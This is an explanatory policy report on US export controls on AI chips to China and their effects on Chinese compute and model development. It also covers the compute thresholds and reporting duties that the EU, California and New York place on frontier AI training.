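Unlike a limit on the number of chips, a cap measured in TPP doesn't loosen as chips get faster. But 50,000 H100s could complete the 10^26 FLOP training run described earlier in about two months at 40% utilization. The cap would therefore have limited how many such projects a country could host, though it would not have prevented the first one.

The rule also had large exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that each customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These orders didn't count against the national cap, so 30 customers together could have imported as much in one year as the cap allowed over three years.

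A data-centre company from a middle-tier country could qualify for more than six times its country's ordinary allowance if it met security and reporting conditions. Big American cloud companies could build in many countries under one approval, as long as they kept at least 75% of their restricted chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7% in any one other country. A company with a million H100s could therefore put 70,000 in one such country, which is more than the national cap. In practice the rule would have limited the number of chips and also steered them towards companies that accepted American oversight.

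In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. As a result, nobody knows how well the rule would have worked. The Trump administration argued that it burdened American companies and offended friendly countries by giving them second-tier status.

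### The replacement

BIS took eighteen months to replace the Diffusion Rule. In the meantime, Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them in neighbouring countries (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The new rule, released on 16 November 2026, formally abolished the Diffusion Rule and its country groups.

The new rule limits what a data centre may provide to a company based in China or another embargoed country, rather than capping countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give such a company access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s. At the same 40% utilization, a cluster that size would take more than ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run.

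The count covers a single data centre or several linked ones. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites are linked if, for example, they share resources or balance workloads as a unified whole. Rentals at unconnected sites seem to count separately. Spreading rentals across such sites would be awkward for anyone trying to train one large model, but much less so for a company running many copies of a finished one.

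The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these countries if they report monthly. BIS can add more countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule's duties for cloud providers are discussed with the other laws on cloud customers.

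### January 2026: an opening for the H200

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still working on that replacement, it loosened the limits on sales to China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. They previously started from a presumption of refusal. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

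The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit, while a B200 exceeds both limits. BIS seems to have set this rule to fit existing chips, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit earlier rules. The requirement that a chip already be on sale makes it harder to design a new one to fit the limits.

An exporter still needs a licence, and must certify among other things that:

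- the exports won't delay its American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from chips meant for the United States
- the TPP it sends to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of what it has shipped to American customers for the same product
- no military user will get the chips or remote access to them
- an independent American laboratory will check every shipment, testing a sample if it chooses

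The volume cap is looser than it may look. It counts all American sales since the product's release, so past sales keep adding to what a company may export. It also applies separately to each product. The rule's introduction states the 50% limit in shipments and its legal text states it in TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single model.

Some of the certifications are much easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure memory bandwidth, and company records show how many chips went to American customers. The promise about factory capacity is harder to check because it depends on what TSMC would have made instead. Even the H200, which TSMC makes on an older process, can compete for capacity now that the company is converting older machines to 3-nanometre work.

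By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records released in November and reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all were H200s, they would total about 13.9 billion TPP, almost 18 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

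Yet none of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling H200s to China. Approvals therefore show what the government would permit, but they can't be used to count the chips in Chinese data centres.

### Congress tries to fix the limits in law

BIS can change its rules whenever the administration wants, and several members of Congress want firmer limits. One bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it after the White House objected. The certification about American orders in the January 2026 rule is a weaker version of the same idea.

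The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a proposal by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It would have required the administration to notify Congress before approving certain chip exports, as it does with major arms sales. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) describes the dispute the bill caused among Republicans. The activist Laura Loomer argued that it took power from the president and that a Democratic House could use it to approve sales to China. Mast called this a lobbying argument from Nvidia.

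WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks got the act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July. By November that version also contained the Chip Security Act, which concerns the tracking of chips, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to become Speaker in January, promised to work to keep them there. So far, this counts against Loomer's prediction.

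On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include all three bills in the final defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but its chances looked good because defence bills have passed every year for half a century.

Reports differ on what the AI OVERWATCH Act would now do. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China. Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier, said a revised version would permanently ban the most advanced chips. Negotiators may have changed the text in between. According to Eastland, the ban wouldn't cover the H200, so the dispute over older chips would continue under BIS's rules.

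Eastland also reports that negotiators softened the MATCH Act. Equipment makers such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, whereas an earlier draft would have banned this servicing. American officials would negotiate with allied governments before imposing the controls on foreign companies.

### Should the United States sell older chips to China?

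The administration and its supporters argue that strict licences can protect national security without giving the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. If Alibaba buys H200s, it may order fewer chips from Huawei, and its engineers will keep writing software for Nvidia hardware, which makes switching later more expensive. The sales also help pay for Nvidia's research. Licensed buyers also have to disclose their foreign cloud customers in restricted countries, which smugglers don't do.

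The strength of this argument depends largely on whether Huawei has too few customers or too few chips. If it lacks customers, American sales take some of them away. If it can't make enough chips, it will sell everything it makes anyway, and the H200s will add to China's total. TrendForce says Chinese cloud companies cut other orders because they were short of GPUs, which suggests that supply was the tighter limit in 2026. The argument about software is more durable, since developers can prefer Nvidia's tools even when they buy both kinds of chip.

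Opponents such as Mast worry that sales would speed up China's military and AI development. They can argue that a chip's age matters less when the buyer can get many of them. By TPP, 2.3 H200s equal one B200, so the approved 880,000 H200s would equal about 387,000 B200s. The H200s would use more electricity and need more networking than the equivalent B200s, but they would still add a very large amount to China's computing power. American developers were renewing contracts on old H100 clusters in 2026, which suggests that outdated chips can still be well worth having.

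The sales could also leave American buyers with fewer chips. If all 880,000 were H200s, they would contain enough high-bandwidth memory for about 430,000 newer accelerators with 288 gigabytes each. The two generations of memory aren't interchangeable, but they are made on the same production lines, so making more of one leaves less capacity for the other. The exporter's certification covers delays to its own American customers, but it doesn't clearly cover delays to Google's or Amazon's chips caused by a memory shortage.

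Refusing to sell chips has an effect only if the buyer can't easily get the computing capacity another way. As long as Chinese companies could rent H200s or better chips in Malaysia, refusing to sell them the hardware mostly changed where the data centre was. That is a good reason to treat the rules on sales, remote access and smuggling as one package. Controls on chipmaking equipment matter just as much, because they help determine whether Huawei can make up for the chips Nvidia doesn't sell.

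## Outcomes of export limits: compute and AI development in China

Export limits are meant to slow AI development in China by reducing the compute available to Chinese developers. Analysts can estimate how much compute these developers have, though with wide margins of error. The effect on AI development is harder to judge.

### How much compute China has

Chinese companies can legally buy foreign chips, buy Chinese chips, buy smuggled chips, or rent chips in other countries. Estimates of China's compute differ mainly because they count different channels. For instance, Epoch AI's figures for chips owned by Chinese customers leave out smuggled and rented chips, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to add up all four.

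| What the estimate counts | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 1.2 million |
| The same, plus a middle estimate of smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | about 1.9 million |
| All four channels (ChinaTalk) | about 2.7 million |
| Compute that China's AI work requires (ChinaTalk) | about 2.8 million |

The first row is an inference. Epoch AI says public smuggling allegations cover almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, equal to about a quarter of China's legal imports and domestic production.

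The last two rows come from two analysts who didn't compare numbers until both had finished. The second analyst, who estimated demand, admits in ChinaTalk that the method involves a lot of guesswork and that both could be wrong. The close match is also a little odd, because if Chinese companies are badly short of chips, they should need much more compute than they have.

Still, 2.7 million H100e is only about an eighth of the 20 million that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Customs records show a similar share. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

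### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, at the top of the range of outside estimates, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output of about 23 million that year. The share would be 6% if Huawei's output were at the top of its estimated interval and Nvidia's at the bottom.

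Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP) that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

Memory is the main limit. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's 2026 chips divide roughly like this:

| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese |
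| 430,000 | HBM from a foreign stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled HBM |

A third of the total therefore depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume and that Huawei doesn't name its supplier.

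CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. But only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Fixing its production problems could quickly give CXMT up to five times as much usable memory from the same factory. Even so, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. On those figures, Huawei would produce around 1% of Nvidia's compute if it used only Chinese HBM.

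Huawei's processors are a problem too. They come mainly from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which has to manage without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Many of the processors in Huawei's best 2025 chip reportedly came from TSMC instead. SMIC loses more of its chips to defects than TSMC does, and the losses rise steeply with the size of the chip:

**share of chips that work ≈ e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)**

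Huawei cut the area of each processor from about 665 to 400 square millimetres between its 2025 and 2026 chips. At an illustrative defect rate of 0.3 per square centimetre, 14% of the larger processors and 30% of the smaller ones would work, so each wafer would yield more than twice as much working silicon.

SMIC can't easily compensate by making more wafers. An analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (The Straits Times) said SMIC's factories were running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC hopes to raise its most advanced production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware).

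These shortages don't rule out a large training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power. It has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, and it uses almost twice as much power per H100e as OpenAI did at the end of 2025. But if all its chips can work on one job, it could complete the 10^26 FLOP run described earlier in about five weeks at 40% utilization. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so 20% utilization may be more realistic, and the run would then take ten weeks.

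### Licensed H200s: approved, sold and delivered

Two accounts of licensed chip sales in 2026 differ, but both can be right because one concerns approvals and the other deliveries. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks alleged that Nvidia had received approvals for hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns*. In July, the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that very few had shipped.

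| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Companies sought permission to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million chips |
| The United States approved | 879,000 chips |
| Delivered by May | None |
| Delivered by July | "Very few" |
| Nvidia's sales, quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 H200s |

The figures up to July come from Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. They don't show how many chips Chinese customers had firmly ordered. The $2.4 billion figure comes from Nvidia, as reported in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, and covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, roughly a tenth of the number approved.

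That is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were waiting in Hong Kong, which would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion at the same prices. Nvidia may not have counted those chips as sales yet, or the number may be wrong. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* also cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. That is probably the best indication of deliveries inside mainland China, and it is a small fraction of the approvals.

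Nvidia announced a halt to these sales on 17 November without giving a reason, but Beijing had already been holding back imports to make companies buy Chinese chips. The 879,000 approved chips would have added roughly as much compute as Huawei's entire 2026 output, so Beijing turned down a large part of what the United States was willing to sell.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the AI compute in China would have been smuggled.

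Epoch AI's smuggling estimate combines two calculations. One starts from public allegations and adjusts for false reports and undetected cases, and the other starts from the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals. Because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI puts the detected share anywhere from 10% to 80%, so the same allegations could imply totals that differ by a factor of eight.

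Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged compute:

| Case | Alleged value | H100e | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of the server maker Supermicro | $2.5 billion | about 141,000 | Indictment; unproven as of April 2026 |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | about $1.7 billion | about 111,000 | Referral to the Justice Department; trade blacklisting |

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly say only that $510 million of servers reached China, though Epoch AI thinks prosecutors believe at least half of the total did. The Megaspeed figure is the number of chips the company imported minus the number Nvidia found at its sites, so it doesn't show where the missing chips went. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department passed the Megaspeed case to the Justice Department in late 2025 and blacklisted the company in November 2026. The proven cases are much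 smaller, including one that involved 1,776 H100s and ended in a plea deal.

Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk built on an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to reach a total of 452,000 H100e, and Epoch AI used part of the same work. Trade statistics are a more useful check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, though customs records also differ for legitimate reasons.

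### Compute rented abroad

Renting chips may have mattered more than smuggling them for training the best Chinese models. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They did much more of this after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Forbes Ukraine in *Китайські Alibaba та ByteDance тренують ШІ-моделі за кордоном, щоб отримати чипи Nvidia*. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, partly on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before they were banned.

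Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. IFP puts the share at nearly a quarter, with smuggled chips providing another fifth. Before the November 2026 rule on remote access, IFP expected overseas rentals to grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that the 2.8 million would have been about a third of China's AI compute, which implies a total of around 8 million H100e.

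Even less is known about rentals from American cloud companies. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute could be raising China's total compute by more than 60%. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably do rent inside the United States but prefer other countries, where the US government has less power to collect intelligence on them.

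### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese developers had for some time been only around six months behind American ones, according to the December 2026 Hindustan Times article. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also called the American lead in model capabilities narrow. The six-month figure is rough because the gap can vary by task and public comparisons leave out unreleased models.

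Chinese developers have complained about their limited compute. At a conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less, according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*. At the same conference, Tang Jie, founder of the developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said the gap with the United States might be widening.

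These remarks may have been partly aimed at Beijing. One analyst cited in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) suggested that the executives were lobbying for permission to buy H200s. Tang also sounded much more optimistic five months later. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long.

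Companies' actions are better evidence than their executives' statements. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, paused new subscriptions as its servers neared capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. After the November rule, Tencent told investors that training its next models would probably take longer, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre plans. Business Standard's *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to Chinese chipmakers* also reports that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Listed companies risk trouble with investors if they invent such problems, though a company could also use a shortage to excuse a late model.

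### Why the gaps don't settle the question

If model quality depended only on compute, six months would be a surprisingly small gap. Analysts at the bank UBS estimate that China's internet leaders invested about a tenth as much as their American peers in 2025. The compute of OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing about fourfold a year, so a developer with a tenth as much would lag by:

**log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years, or 20 months**

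Chinese developers have evidently made up much of the difference in other ways. DeepSeek has published methods for training models with fewer chips, and some Western researchers have adopted them. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers to many questions. They also rent chips abroad, which lets them use more compute than they own.

A six-month gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show whether the limits worked. Without them, the same engineers might have had the same techniques and several times the compute, and Chinese models might now be level with American ones or ahead. But the limits may have done little if Chinese companies would have lacked the money or customers to use many more chips.

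The gap in chips is equally ambiguous evidence of the export limits' effect. Even without the limits, American companies would probably have bought most of the world's accelerators, because they had far more to spend. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan testified to Congress that access to both compute and capital constrains Chinese developers. Beijing also widened the gap by refusing the H200. Huawei's weakness is due more to limits on chipmaking machines and HBM than to limits on selling finished accelerators.

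Budgets for 2027 suggest that money isn't the whole explanation. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Yet its overall spending is expected to fall, and growth in AI investment by Chinese cloud companies is expected to slow. A company limited only by money would presumably spend its whole budget on whatever chips it could get. The report of these plans relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with SMIC's factories running at full capacity.

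### Did the limits work?

China's dependence on foreign chips is a strong argument for export limits. By IFP's figures, rented and smuggled compute make up over 40% of China's supply, and Chinese companies would have little reason to accept the cost and legal risk of smuggling if Huawei could sell them enough good chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even if Chinese developers can train a competitive model, they need many more chips to serve it to millions of people and run experiments for the next one.

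Critics can point out that the limits were meant to slow Chinese AI, yet several years later it is close behind American AI. They also worry that scarcity has made Chinese companies better at doing without American chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the controls coincided with faster chip development in China and probably encouraged efficient models that anyone can download. DeepSeek worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 model to Ascend chips before releasing it in April 2026. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators (examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). If that is true, China can already do large training runs without Nvidia chips.

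UBS forecasts that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. This is weaker evidence for critics of the export limits than it looks, because Chinese chipmakers would have most of the market if foreign chips stayed out, however few chips they made. Huawei's total output matters more, and it is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. The limits may well have sped up the growth of China's chip industry, but the Chinese government wanted self-sufficiency anyway, and its refusal of the H200 suggests that it would protect Huawei even if Nvidia could sell freely.

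The commission's paper argues that chip limits mainly affect the training of frontier models, while much of China's advantage comes from using AI in factories and collecting data there. Efficient open models reduce the compute needed for this work. If AI matters most in factories, the limits could slow frontier training and still leave much of China's progress unaffected.

The limits have probably deprived Chinese developers of a lot of compute and delayed them somewhat, but it is unclear from the evidence whether the delay is a few months or a few years. The earlier rules were also a weak test of denying compute to China, because they left so many ways to get Nvidia chips. Nvidia sold almost $18 billion of H20s in China before April 2025, about 220,000 H100e, and Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad.

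The November 2026 rule should be a stronger test because it restricts large-scale renting. Its effects on models will take time to appear. Developers trained many of the models due in early 2027 before it came into force, and the largest companies have stockpiles. A widening gap would be hard to attribute to the rule alone, because American developers have cracked down on distillation at the same time.

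## Laws on training runs and cloud customers: thresholds and reporting duties

Export limits don't stop American AI developers from buying as many chips as they can afford at home, but these developers may have to tell a government how they use the chips. Since 2023, lawmakers have based such reporting duties mainly on the total compute used to train a model. They have also tried, with less success so far, to make cloud companies check and report on customers who rent compute.

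### What each law counts, and who reports

| Law | What it counts | Who reports | Main deadlines | Recipient | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, models | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 with mainly biological data | Developer | Ongoing, from the planning stage | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | Whoever buys, builds or holds the cluster | Ongoing | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
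| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Developer | Two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or its developer learns that it will | European Commission | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Developer | At a model's release; 15 days after discovering an incident | The public; Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Developer | At a model's release; 72 hours after establishing an incident | The public; Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |

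President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 is the only one of these to cover hardware as well as models. It required developers to report their planned and current training runs, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. In January 2024 the White House said that the Commerce Department had begun demanding this information under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on strategic industries. Commerce proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposal became a rule. The reports stayed confidential, so the order left almost no public evidence of whether such reporting works.

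The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning roughly that its failure or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. The developer has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold does. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

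California and New York put developers into two tiers. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a basic report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. New York's law originally defined large developers by $100 million of spending on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced that test with California's revenue test. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

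The deadlines for reporting incidents still differ. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one did, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death. The New York report can be very short. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists its contents as the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

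No American law now in place requires a developer to announce a large training run before it starts. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers a company that has only begun training, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but most of the law's deadlines depend on a release or an incident. The main exception is a quarterly summary of the risks from models that large developers use internally, which could alert the state to a powerful model before the public sees it. The EU's two-week notice period starts earlier, as soon as a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before the run begins.

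The EU's maximum penalties are also much larger than New York's. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU maximum is $300 million. Even New York's higher fine is less than three hours of that company's revenue, so the state probably has to rely more on the embarrassment of a public case.

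The American laws may not last in their present form. The White House opposes many state AI laws, and it helped stop a Utah bill with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds by calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). However, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, which also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits.

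A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a November revision by the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would also require disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes by the start of December.

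### What counts as training compute

A developer rarely makes a model in a single run. It trains the model on a huge body of text, then fine-tunes it on smaller sets of examples, and may use other models to generate part of the training data. Whether a model exceeds the threshold can depend on which of these steps count toward its training compute.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, training compute includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate data and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. Each step is below the 10^25 threshold, but the total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

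The American definitions are a little narrower. They count the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, but they don't mention synthetic data. If the same developer did ten times as much of everything, its total would be 1.05 × 10^26 with synthetic data and 9 × 10^25 without it, which is just under the threshold in California and New York. A regulator might insist that generating the data is part of training, but the developer would have a reasonable case for leaving it out.

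The EU definition counts only floating-point operations. The American laws count "integer or floating-point" operations, which prevents a developer from avoiding the count by training with integers.

Developers can estimate the total from the size of the model and its data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took slightly more than 10^25. Estimates this imprecise are adequate for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but they would be a poor basis for banning a model.

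Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also generally takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. This spares thousands of small firms from those duties, but someone could also use a small amount of compute to remove a model's safety training without becoming its legal developer.

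### How large is a cluster of 10^20 operations per second?

The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 applied to machines in one data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second" for training AI. The order didn't say how many bits each number should have. An H100 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity, and twice as many with 8-bit numbers:

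**10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16 bits**

**10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 H100s at 8 bits**

The owner of a cluster of 81,000 H100s, about the size of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, would have to report under the second reading but not the first. The words "for training AI" don't show which reading is right, because developers train in both formats. Counting the advertised 8-bit speed with sparsity would lower the threshold further, to about 25,000 chips. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule excluded sparsity but didn't name a number format.

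Newer chips make the problem worse because they can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. Reaching the threshold would take about 44,000 of Nvidia's B200s at 16 bits, but only 11,000 at 4 bits. In 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit numbers, so an owner couldn't safely dismiss the 4-bit figure as theoretical.

A future rule could fix this by naming one number format or by using TPP, the export-control score that multiplies speed by bit length. The threshold at 16 bits equals 1.6 billion TPP. An H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, so about 101,000 H100s would reach the threshold in either format.

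The threshold was also too high to cover every cluster capable of a reportable training run. The cluster of 32,000 H100s that can do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days runs at about 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second at 16 bits and 6.3 × 10^19 at 8 bits, both below the threshold. Its owner would have had nothing to report, although the developer using it would have had to report the training run.

### How many models will pass the thresholds?

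A fixed threshold covers more models each year because chips get cheaper and developers have more money to spend. At the one-year H100 price of March 2026, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million, which many well-funded start-ups can afford.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts, with 90% intervals, that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. Epoch AI also forecast in 2025 that about ten notable models would be above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A constant annual growth rate between those two numbers would give about 45 in 2028, at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range.

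It is too early to judge how accurate these forecasts are. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. To fall within Kumar and Manning's range, that number would have to grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 each year, which seems plausible. But the count relies on estimates, because many developers no longer disclose their training compute.

A later development could make the forecasts too high. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company put more effort into improving a smaller model after its main training run. Forecasts that extend the growth of past training runs don't account well for such changes. However, Epoch AI expected training compute to grow again with later models.

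The laws could eventually provide better numbers. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and California requires a report for every new model above 10^26 operations. These reports may not reveal the exact compute, though. In New York, a developer can meet the requirement with the model card that usually accompanies a release, and can remove trade secrets from it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

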